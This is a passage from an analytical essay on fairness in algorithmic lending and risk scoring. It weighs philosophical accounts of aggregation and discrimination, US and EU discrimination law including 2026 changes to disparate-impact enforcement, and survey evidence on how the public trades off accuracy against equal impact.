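Several philosophers reject this kind of addition. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek denied that numbers matter in themselves, even when each person would lose the same amount. If a drug could save either one stranger or five, he would toss a coin to give each person the same chance. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagined a man trapped in a television station and in severe pain. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thought they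 should free him however large the audience, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

Alex Voorhoeve defended a position between Taurek's and the utilitarian's in a 2014 article, "How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?". On his view, claims can be added together only if each is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest claim on the other side. Enough people facing permanent confinement to bed can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people facing a very minor harm can. One difficulty is that the ranking of two policies can depend on whether a third is available, because a claim may be relevant in one comparison and irrelevant in another.

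For the lender with 700 loans, Voorhoeve's limit probably makes no difference. An applicant in A stands to lose 0.8 and one in B stands to gain 0.2, which are similar enough that the number of people on each side should count. In the fraud case, the limit would exclude taxpayers' claims of one euro each, but not the claims of other families who would go without support if fraud emptied the budget. The deployer therefore needs to know where the savings go.

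John Broome's 1990 essay "Fairness" separates what is fair from what is best overall. Broome defines a claim as a reason to give a person something they are owed. Fairness requires that people's claims be satisfied in proportion to their strength. When a good cannot be divided, a lottery can give each person a chance that matches the strength of their claim.

Suppose an applicant's claim to a loan is proportional to their chance of repaying. Applicants at 0.6 should then have two thirds as much chance of a loan as applicants at 0.9. If the lender distributes its 700 loans among people with these two scores by a lottery weighted this way, each person at 0.9 has a 64% chance and each person at 0.6 has a 42% chance. Group A would receive about 445 loans and group B about 255, and the approval gap would narrow from 30 points to 19 without the lender considering anyone's group. The lender's profit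 would fall to about 261 units. Broome allows that a large loss to the general good can justify some unfairness, so his account does not require the lender to hold the lottery.

The assumption about claims is disputable. A good chance of repaying gives the bank a reason to lend, but may not mean that the bank owes the applicant anything. Patients who need treatment and residents legally entitled to benefits have much clearer claims. Proportional fairness also faces a form of the levelling-down objection, because a lender that refuses everyone satisfies all claims to the same degree. Broome can answer that such a lender treats people fairly but still fails to give them what they are owed.

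### Values with no common scale

The three-way tie at 1,050 units depends on counting one unit of the bank's profit as equal to one unit of benefit to an applicant. Nobody has measured that exchange rate, and it may not exist. Though Parfit uses figures throughout his lecture, he cautions that differences in how well off people are may be imprecise "even in reality".

Ruth Chang's work on hard choices suggests a way to test whether two options are equal. If the present policy and extending in B were equally good, a tiny improvement to one would make it the better choice. Suppose the present policy earned 491 units instead of 490. If a thoughtful banker is still torn, the two policies were not equal, though neither was better. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), Chang calls such options "on a par". They can be compared, but not by assigning exact weights to their merits and adding them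 up.

If Chang is right, more data on the borrowers may not settle the choice. She thinks that a person facing options on a par can choose by committing to one of them. One bank might commit to wider access to credit and extend more credit to group B, while another with the same applicants keeps its present policy, and neither has necessarily made a mistake. Cutting credit to group A is not on a par with either policy unless equality has great value in itself, because compared with the present policy it is worse for the bank and group A and no better for group B.

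## Are there interests that may not be traded away, in ethics or in law?

The utilitarian sum, maximin and the other rules for comparing lending policies rank them by how well off people end up, regardless of how the lender treats people to get there. If refusing every applicant of one religion pleased enough prejudiced customers, that policy would rank highest by the utilitarian sum. Many people think a bank should reject it without calculating the sum, and the sum would be no defence in a discrimination case.

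### A value to weigh, or a limit on weighing

Some people treat fairness as a value like profit or safety, which a large enough gain in something else can outweigh. Others treat non-discrimination as a constraint, a limit on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. Robert Nozick described constraints of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The two views can lead to different decisions even when the goal is to reduce discrimination. Suppose a bank could persuade two rivals to stop refusing women by agreeing to refuse women at one of its own branches. Someone who wants as little discrimination as possible should accept the deal. If non-discrimination is a constraint, the bank must turn it down, even though more women will then go without loans.

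A constraint can also exclude some interests from the weighing, as American employment law does with customers' prejudices. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by Justice Department lawyers, would give employers much more freedom in other respects, but it still classes hiring to suit customers' racial preferences as intentional discrimination.

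Every lender has to distinguish between people, so a constraint has to specify which distinctions it forbids. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Deborah Hellman argues that a distinction is wrong when it demeans people, which means that it treats them as having lower moral worth and that whoever draws it has enough power to put them down. Whether an act demeans depends on what it means in its society, not on what the person intended. A head teacher who seats pupils on two sides of a hall by surname does them no wrong, but seating them by race would demean the Black pupils because of the history of segregation.

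In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Benjamin Eidelson argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when the reasoning behind it shows disrespect for someone as a person. A decision-maker can do this by giving someone's interests less weight than other people's, or by failing to treat them as an individual who has shaped their own life. If a lender has an applicant's full repayment record but refuses her because only 51% of group B repay, the lender ignores what she has done with her own money.

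The lender's current policy seems to pass both tests. Only people with a score of 0.9 get loans, and a cutoff tied to repayment does not obviously express contempt for anyone. On Eidelson's account, though, the lender has still wronged people in group B if it never looked for a better model because it did not care whether they got loans. Another lender with the same model and cutoff may have wronged nobody.

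Both accounts are harder to apply to software than to people. A model has no attitudes, so any disrespect must come from the people who built it or chose to use it, and they may not know which patterns it relies on. If the public doesn't know either, it is unclear what social meaning those patterns could have.

Neither account requires equal statistics. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman treats unequal error ratios only as a warning sign and points out that better predictions would reduce the problem.

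### When a constraint hurts the people it protects

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, object that constraints can harm the groups they are meant to protect. Sharad Goel, who studies algorithms in criminal justice, makes this case in the abstract of a talk posted as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. The constraints he criticizes include a ban on using group membership and a requirement that error rates be equal. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), he and Sam Corbett-Davies give the example of women in Broward County, who reoffended less often than men with similar criminal records. A risk score that ignores sex therefore overstates women's risk, and a judge who relies on it will detain some women unnecessarily. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it allowed the use of a version of COMPAS that considered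 sex to improve its accuracy.

Equal selection rates can cause the same kind of harm. If a default hurts a borrower twice as much as a repaid loan helps them, closing the approval gap leaves group B worse off on average.

Someone who believes in constraints can accept all of this. Telling a judge that a woman is less likely to reoffend than a man with the same record does not demean her, so a constraint against demeaning treatment would not forbid it. The objection works against crude constraints, such as "never use sex" or "always equalise error rates", but it is weaker against Hellman's or Eidelson's, which forbid fewer things.

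A narrower constraint is harder to apply because somebody has to interpret it. Any official can check whether a model uses sex as an input, but people will disagree about whether a model is demeaning. A consequentialist may therefore favour a simple ban, even one that occasionally does harm, if lenders would abuse the freedom to make exceptions.

### Hedden's coins

Brian Hedden argues more directly against treating statistical measures as constraints. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) describes a case in which everyone carries a coin with its own known chance of landing heads. People go at random into one of two rooms, and an algorithm predicts heads for each coin whose chance is above a half. Nobody could predict the tosses better, and the algorithm ignores the rooms, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone.

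A version with 20 people in each room shows what happens to the statistics. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 0.125 chance. In room B, 10 people have a 0.6 chance and 10 have a 0.4 chance. If the coins land exactly as often as their chances suggest, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share landing heads | 50% | 50% |
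| Selection rate: share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |

Everything except the base rate differs between the rooms. Hedden concludes that none of these equalities is necessary for fairness. Calibration within groups is the only criterion he considers that the example does not rule out, because the coins' labels are equally reliable in both rooms. He allows that using a fair algorithm may still be unjust, for example because of its effects on people whom society has already treated badly.

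In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. Hedden's algorithm bases each prediction on a fact about the person's own coin, whereas a credit model bases its prediction on what happened to other people who resembled the applicant on paper. Someone who would have repaid can therefore lose a loan because strangers defaulted. The four researchers think the difference between these two kinds of prediction matters morally. If it does, the members of a group who repeatedly lose out this way may have a complaint about unequal error rates that nobody in Hedden's example has.

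In *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* (2022), Benjamin Eva proposes a different criterion, which the coins satisfy. He argues that if two groups' average scores differ, the difference should match the difference in their base rates. The lender's average scores are 0.69 for group A and 0.51 for group B, which equal the groups' repayment rates, so the lender passes. But a lender could also pass by giving everyone in a group the same score, which would be a poor way to treat people as individuals.

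Hedden's coin example refutes the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair, but it gives an auditor little reassurance about a real system. In the example, we know that the information is perfect and that people reached their rooms by chance. In lending, the records may be wrong, and the groups may differ because of past injustice. Unequal error rates are still useful evidence of unfairness there, although a lender can have them without having wronged anybody. If there are interests that the lender may not trade away, they concern how it treats people, and it cannot identify them from error rates alone.

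### A different threshold for each group

Lending to applicants at 0.6 in group B but not in group A is about as hard a test of the two views as any policy can be. It closes the approval gap at a lower cost than any other policy based on the same scores, but it treats people with identical prospects differently because of their group.

The case against it starts with the 300 people in group A who also have a score of 0.6. One of them may have the same income and the same missed payments as a successful applicant in group B. If she asks why the bank refused her, the true answer is that she belongs to group A. The bank can't reply that group B is poorer on average, because she might be poorer than the applicant who got the loan. She can object even if the bank has plenty of money and no loan to group B would otherwise have gone to her, because her complaint is that the bank gave her application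 less consideration than someone else's. On Eidelson's account, she has a reason to take that personally.

Hellman's account is less favourable to her. If group A has higher status in its society, a policy that helps group B probably does not mark group A's members as inferior. Two leading accounts of wrongful discrimination can therefore lead to different conclusions about this policy, and a lender who decides to respect constraints still has to choose between the accounts.

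Defenders of separate thresholds often say that the thresholds correct a score that serves one group worse. That is plainly right if the score is too low for that group. When the lender's records counted late payers as defaulters, group B applicants who scored 0.6 actually had a 75% chance of repaying, which is above the break-even point of two thirds. Approving them applies the same standard to both groups. A single cutoff would treat the groups unequally in this case, because it would require group B applicants to have a higher true chance of repaying.

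A score can also serve a group worse by being less informative about it. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), found that American credit scores predicted default less precisely for historically under-served groups, mainly because their credit files contained less information. They estimated that equally precise scores would cut the disparities in mortgage approval by about half. People in group B who would repay could fairly complain about such a score, but a lower cutoff approves everyone at 0.6, including the 40% who will default. Only better information, such as a record of rent payments, could distinguish those who would repay from those who would not.

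With the original numbers, a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance in both groups, so extending in group B is redistribution, not correction. It may still be right, either because the worse off should have priority or because society owes group B something for past injustice. Anyone who supports it would need to defend it on such grounds and answer the refused applicant in group A. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) similarly concludes that group-specific thresholds can be justified in one social setting and unjustified in another, even when they equalise the same measure.

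A less contentious use of group membership is to make scores more accurate while applying the same cutoff to everyone. The same fact can mean different things in two groups, as frequent job changes might, and a model that includes group membership can account for the difference. Hellman thinks developers avoid this because they overestimate the legal barrier, wrongly assuming that American law forbids every use of race.

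### Disparate impact in American law

American discrimination law includes both a constraint and a form of weighing. The rule against disparate treatment forbids decision-makers from treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Under the rule against disparate impact, a practice that applies to everyone can still be unlawful if it harms one group more without a good enough justification.

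The second rule comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test, both of which excluded more Black applicants than white ones. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well, and the Supreme Court held that the company had broken Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, whatever it had intended. Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991. It has three steps:

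1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with a smaller disparity.

Until July 2026 federal credit regulations contained a similar test, and courts still apply one to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act.

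The lender's present policy clearly meets the first step, since it approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B. With 1,000 applicants in each group, that gap is about 14 times the standard error, far more than chance could explain. Developers often rely instead on the "four-fifths rule", which flags a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate. Group B's rate is 40% of group A's, so the rule flags this policy too. But *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that this is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it flags some practices wrongly and misses others. The rule can also mislead a lender choosing between remedies. Approving everyone at 0.6 or more raises the ratio to 63%, but the gap stays at 30 points. Cutting group A's approval rate to group B's raises the ratio to 100% without helping anyone.

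The lender has a good answer at the second step, provided its scores are accurate. It refuses people who score 0.6 because it would lose an average of 0.2 units on each loan to them.

An applicant might then propose extending in B as the alternative. This cuts profit by 12%, so the lender can argue that it does not serve the business as well. More seriously, it uses a different cutoff for each group. If A and B are races or sexes, that is disparate treatment. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly bans different cutoff scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress passed that ban after a dispute over a federal aptitude test on which officials had ranked each candidate only against others of the same racial group.

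The lender could once have used an exception in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending but allows "special purpose credit programs" for disadvantaged groups. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulations under the Act, has now mostly closed this exception to commercial lenders. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change, for-profit programmes may no longer select people by race, colour, national origin or sex. The conditions for non-profit programmes have not changed.

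### The search for a less discriminatory model

The lender might do better with the second model described earlier, which earned the same profit and cut the approval gap to 20 points with one cutoff for everyone. The lender could lose at the third step if it knows about this model and refuses to use it.

Usually, though, nobody knows whether such a model exists until someone looks. Emily Black, Pauline Kim and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that the law should require developers and deployers in housing, employment and credit to make a reasonable search before they use a model, and to keep searching afterwards. Many models usually fit the same data about equally well, so when one has a disparate impact, another with a smaller impact probably exists. The company is also far better placed to find it than a refused applicant, who has neither the data nor the code.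 Black and colleagues doubt that a company can call a disparity necessary if a modest search would have avoided it.

It is hard to say when a search for a less discriminatory algorithm is finished. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas show that a purely numerical definition is flawed, because a model that looks better on the data used to find it may do no better on new people. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a company can search, but present evidence that these limits are weak. They conclude that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness.

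In simple cases, it is possible to prove that no less discriminatory model performs well enough. Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun (2024) developed a method for linear models, which add up weighted facts about each applicant. The method either finds such a model or certifies that none exists. The certificate covers only linear models built from the same facts, so a company with a certificate could still have missed a better model of another type or a useful new source of data.

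People also disagree about how well an alternative must perform. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, monitored the online lender Upstart under an agreement with civil rights groups, but the firm and Upstart could not agree on how to judge whether a less discriminatory model was accurate enough to adopt. The Office of Legal Counsel sets the strictest standard, requiring the person suing to prove that the alternative is equally effective, taking its costs into account. A model that narrowed the lender's gap by 20 points at a cost of one unit might not meet that standard.

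Lawyers also dispute whether the search is itself discriminatory, since the developer uses group data to compare models and then picks one partly because it narrows a racial gap. The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim distinguishes between taking away results that people have already earned and designing a fairer test before anyone takes it. Choosing a fairer model is closer to designing a fairer test, since nobody is entitled to the model that a bank happened to train first.

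The Office of Legal Counsel would go further than *Ricci*. It considers even a race-neutral choice intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter racial balance. But it also treats an employer's refusal of an equally good, less discriminatory alternative as possible evidence of bias. These positions are hard to combine. An employer that rejects a less discriminatory model may be suspected of bias, but adopting it to narrow the racial gap would count as intentional discrimination.

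### Proportionality in European law

EU law calls disparate impact indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers employment and goods and services offered to the public. It prohibits a neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". A 2004 directive sets the same test for indirect sex discrimination in goods and services.

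Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim for the lender. A 2023 EU directive strengthens the lender's case by requiring lenders to grant consumer credit only when the borrower is likely to keep up the payments. A cutoff based on accurate scores is an appropriate means to that aim. To show that the cutoff is necessary, the lender would have to rule out equally effective means that do less harm, and the second model would again make that difficult.

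European courts can then ask whether a policy's harm is out of proportion to its aim, a question that the American test does not openly include. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had put the meters in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town at least six metres up to stop tampering, while customers elsewhere had them at eye level. The EU's Court of Justice told the national court that it must weigh the harm to residents against the aim even if nothing else would work as well. A court could therefore accept that every fairer lending policy costs money and still find the present one unlawful because the saving is too small to justify the harm. This lender would probably win, because closing the gap by a neutral route would cost it a lot, but a bank that could close most of a gap for 1% of its profit might lose.

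European law also sets a limit, because extending in B would be direct discrimination, which a lender generally cannot justify by its good results. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of accurate statistics. Finland's discrimination tribunal applied the same principle to credit scoring in 2018. A lender had refused credit to a man with no record of missed payments, using a score that included his sex, first language and place of residence. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal prohibited the practice and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

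EU member states may adopt "positive action" to make up for a group's disadvantages. In employment cases, however, the Court of Justice has rejected rules that automatically prefer a less qualified candidate. A lender could not rely on positive action without a basis in national law.

| Legal question | Present policy | Extend in B |
|---|---|---|
| US: is there a disparity in approvals? | Yes, 50% against 20% | No |
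| US: does the business need the practice? | Probably, if the scores are accurate | Does not arise |
| US: is there a less discriminatory alternative? | Possibly, if another model earns as much | Does not arise |
| US: does the lender treat people differently because of their group? | No | Yes, so unlawful for race or sex |
| EU: is the practice proportionate? | Probably, unless a fairer neutral policy would cost little | Does not arise |
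| EU: does the lender treat people differently because of their group? | No | Yes, so unlawful without a basis in positive action |

In both systems, then, the lender may not use the cheapest policy for closing the gap. It can still correct its records, buy better data, change the target variable or choose a different model, as long as it applies the same rule to everyone.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

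The American half of that table is changing. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact liability. The Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money in December 2025. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has also stopped pursuing such claims. In June 2026 the EEOC adopted a national plan that prioritises intentional discrimination. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports a similar decision by the Federal Trade Commission.

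The most important change for the lender is the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that took effect on 21 July and limits the Act to intentional discrimination. For car loans, credit cards and other credit unrelated to housing, federal regulators will no longer require the lender to justify its 30-point gap or look for a better model.

The rule makes it easier for lenders to leave a disparity alone, but harder to reduce it. It restricts special credit programmes and prohibits neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as proxies with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people by group. Some fairness methods use proxies in roughly this way, including the one that Wilms and Heitz found was using other facts in place of the group label. A lender that chose such a method to help group B could now face a claim of intentional discrimination.

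The rule may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a court in Washington to strike it down, and Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a second lawsuit on 29 October, by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers. The critics argue that regulators, courts and Congress had accepted disparate impact claims in lending for fifty years. The CFPB answers that the wording of the Act does not support such claims. In the meantime, the Act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid.

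In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 keeps the three steps but weakens each one. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid purpose, and tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion leaves Title VII unchanged and that applicants can still sue.

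Lawyers dispute its reasoning. In a reply whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the reasoning misdescribes how the test works and misreads the statute. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that any screening tool, whether software or Duke Power's intelligence test, should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. The EEOC, however, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring tests, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

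The Supreme Court may soon affect what developers can do to narrow a gap. On 19 October it agreed to hear a case about selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that parents accuse the district of designing a race-neutral policy to admit fewer Asian American pupils. Lower courts dismissed the case because those pupils were still not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a neutral policy intentionally discriminates. If the parents win, someone in group A might find it easier to challenge a model that the lender chose because it helped group B, even if group A still had the higher approval rate.

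Some states are upholding or strengthening protections against disparate impact as the federal government retreats from them. In their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of Massachusetts, California, New York and eleven other states maintain that liability for unjustified disparate impact remains legal and enforceable, and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite the statutes. According to NCLC, New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's fair lending law can cover disparate impact. Maryland strengthened its housing law in May 2026, and since January, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups. A lender or employer that operates nationally therefore can't rely on the federal retreat unless it runs different systems in different states.

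Private lawsuits also continue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that Workday's screening software led employers to reject him for scores of jobs. Workday replied that it only supplies software. The court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court accepted this theory because the customers had plausibly handed Workday the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for older applicants across the country to join the age claim.

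On 22 June 2026 the judge allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools in that state. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, as The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* reports. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law. No court has decided whether the software discriminates, but the rulings mean that a developer can't safely leave it to customers to choose the model and search for alternatives.

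In Europe the discrimination directives still apply in full, but the EU's AI Act has changed. The Act classes most AI for credit scoring and recruitment as high-risk, and developers of these systems will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. An amendment in force since July postponed that duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products covered by EU safety law, such as toys. The Act does not prescribe a measure of fairness or a maximum gap, so the lender would have chosen between lending policies even without the delay. For another year it can do so without the checks the Act will require, but an applicant in group B can already sue it over the result.

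## Who should make the choice, and what do affected people want?

Discrimination law rules out some of the lender's options but leaves the lender to choose among the rest. For example, the lender may keep its present policy or approve everyone at 0.6 or more in both groups. The second policy would give loans to 360 more people who would repay and 240 more who would default, and it would cost the lender 120 units. The lender keeps those 120 units if it decides against the change. The people it refuses have no say, and few of them will ever know that it had an alternative.

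The lender's stake in the decision may lead it to decide wrongly. Even if it decides well, people can question its right to decide. A bank can partly defend that right because it is risking its own money and applicants can try another bank. A court that uses a risk score to decide whom to jail can't make this defense, and neither can a city that uses one to choose which benefit claimants to investigate. Defendants and claimants can't go elsewhere, and the court and the city get their authority from the public, which includes the people they jail or investigate.

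### Regulators who criticise without ranking

A legislature, or a regulator acting on its behalf, could settle these questions. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) argue in *Fair-Enough AI* that lawmakers have mostly avoided doing so. They imagine a court system choosing between three tools that predict which defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. Option A is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk of Black and male defendants. Option B treats the groups evenly but makes slightly more errors about defendants in every group. Option C is as accurate as A and as even as B, but it needs more sensitive personal data. Official guidance calls for accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias without ranking them, so critics can condemn the court whichever tool it picks.

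One of Bambauer and Zarsky's real examples comes from the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which lists a lender's model as discriminatory because it quoted higher prices to applicants from a historically Black university. The study behind this accusation compared three invented applicants who differed only in having attended Howard, New Mexico State or New York University. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that degrees from these universities differ in average commercial value. They raise two questions that the *Blueprint* leaves open. The first is whether the accusation would stand if Howard graduates paid the same as graduates of a mostly white university with similar career prospects. The second is how much extra interest all borrowers should pay so that the lender can ignore where people studied.

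Bambauer and Zarsky think lawmakers avoid ranking the competing values because of political incentives, not bad faith. A lawmaker who ranks them must announce that some kind of unfairness is acceptable, which angers the people who suffer it. They expect lawmakers to keep avoiding this, so they advise firms to make the tradeoffs deliberately and record their reasons. Unless the law sets a priority, they would accept almost any conscientious and well-considered choice as "fair enough".

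Bambauer and Zarsky's rule does not excuse a fault that a firm could reasonably discover and could fix without making the system significantly worse in another way. The lender would fail this test if it kept its present model when the second model earned as much with a smaller gap. They also want firms to ask first whether they need to sort people. If little separates the applicants, or the available measures of merit are very poor, a lottery or a queue may be better.

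This proposal lets the firm rank the values because nobody else has. Yet Bambauer and Zarsky themselves describe designing a fair algorithm as mainly a policy task. A lender that ranks profit above access to credit is deciding a public question privately, even if it keeps good records. If every lender conscientiously made the same choice, Group B would face a 20% approval rate everywhere, although no public body had decided that it should.

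Bambauer and Zarsky could reply that somebody has to choose in the meantime, and that writing down the reasons lets legislators see the choice and overrule it. They also observe that judges and loan officers already make these tradeoffs, only less visibly. These are good reasons not to punish firms for breaking rules that didn't exist, but weaker reasons to think that firms have the authority to choose. They are weakest for a public body such as the court, which could ask the legislature to set the priority.

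### What the public chooses

If legislators will not choose, a deployer could ask the public. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked 1,975 US adults to choose between two algorithms. One ignored group membership and was more accurate, but made more mistakes about a group such as women or people with disabilities. The other was less accurate but affected the groups more equally. Each person judged 12 cases about loans, insurance or health care, for a total of 23,700 choices. The researchers varied the details at random.

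Participants chose the equal-impact algorithm in 53.5% of cases. Support fell from 65% when it was 5 percentage points less accurate to 39% when it was 20 points less accurate. Support rose from 47% to 61% as the other algorithm's disadvantage to the group grew from 5% to 20%. Whether loans or treatments were scarce made no detectable difference, but support varied widely by party, at 66% among Democrats, 54% among Independents and 33% among Republicans.

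The researchers worried that people might not understand such percentages, so they ran a second experiment, with 594 participants, that used concrete numbers. In one version, the more accurate algorithm wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the equal-impact algorithm wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in each group.

| Accuracy lost by choosing equal impact | Chose equal impact, first experiment | Chose equal impact, second experiment (estimate) |
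|---|---|---|
| 2 points | not tested | 83% |
| 5 points | 65% | 68% |
| 10 points | 56% | 38% |
| 15 points | not tested | 15% |
| 20 points | 39% | excluded because of a misprint |

A majority of participants supported equal impact at a loss of 10 points in the first experiment but not in the second. Participants in the second experiment considered only loans and were told that accuracy raises a bank's profits. They were also a different sample, so the results don't show which of these differences explains the change.

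*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) found much less concern for equality. About 9,000 Americans compared pairs of decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic, and chose one from each pair to decide on bail or loans. The descriptions gave each decision-maker's rate of crime or default and the shares of white and minority people it wrongly jailed or refused a loan. The gap between those two shares influenced choices least. In the bail version, respondents valued closing a gap of 20 percentage points about as much as cutting both groups' rates of wrongful detention by 3 points.

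Respondents did give roughly a third more weight to the minority rate of wrongful detention than to the white rate. This looks more like prioritizing a disadvantaged group than valuing equality itself. When the researchers asked directly about priorities in bail decisions, 26% of people put fairness first and 20% put low rates of wrongful detention first, the reverse of the order their choices implied. They may have given the answer they thought they should. Respondents also had to subtract to find the gap between the two rates, which could have reduced its influence, although graduates and people who took longer over the survey gave it no more weight. Unlike Mourali and colleagues, Bansak and Paulson found that Democrats and Republicans ranked the measures similarly.

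The lender could not take its answer from either study, because neither measured views on lost profit or on treating people differently when they have the same score. Extending loans in group B would slightly raise the lender's accuracy, so a survey about accuracy and equal impact would show no downside to that policy.

### Turning preferences into a policy

*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that starts from the consequences of a decision. Its example is a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, which represents people too poor to hire a lawyer. Clients who miss a court date can end up in jail, and some miss it because they have no transport. The office could pay for rides for some clients, but not for all of them.

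To get the most people to court, the office would rank clients by how much a ride raises their chance of attending, divided by the cost of the ride. The researchers simulated this with 22,283 of the office's past cases, assuming that a ride costs $5 a mile and always gets the client to court. Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. With a budget of $80,000, the office would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client.

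Under the proposed method, stakeholders first state how much they value each outcome. They might value a court appearance more for someone whom the police often stop, since that person is more likely to go to jail over a missed date. They also set a penalty for unequal spending. The utility of a policy is then:

average value of outcomes − sum over groups of λ × |average spending on the group − average spending on everyone|

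The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, and λ is the weight that the stakeholders give it. An optimiser then finds the policy with the highest utility within the budget. It works out how likely the office should be to offer a ride to each type of client. With a thousand types of client and ten groups, this takes a second or two.

The lender could use the same method with a penalty of λ units per point on its approval gap. Since closing the gap by lending more in group B costs 2 units per point, the optimiser will leave the gap as it is if λ is below 2 and close it completely if λ is above 2. The disagreement is entirely about what λ should be.

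The researchers polled 136 Americans about an imaginary place where half the residents are Black and Black residents live farther from the courthouse. The vast majority would accept fewer court appearances overall so that more rides to court went to Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both gave Black clients about half the rides on average, but opinions within each party varied widely. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* reports a similar poll of 144 people, in which only 19% chose the option that got the most people to court. In that example, the most efficient plan gave Black residents about 30% of the rides and got 730 more people to court, only slightly more than the 710 under an equal split.

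The office must settle on one policy, and the average answer may suit few respondents. The poll also let respondents choose only how to share out rides, although Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that discouraging judges from ordering the arrest of people who miss court may be simpler and more effective.

### What affected people want

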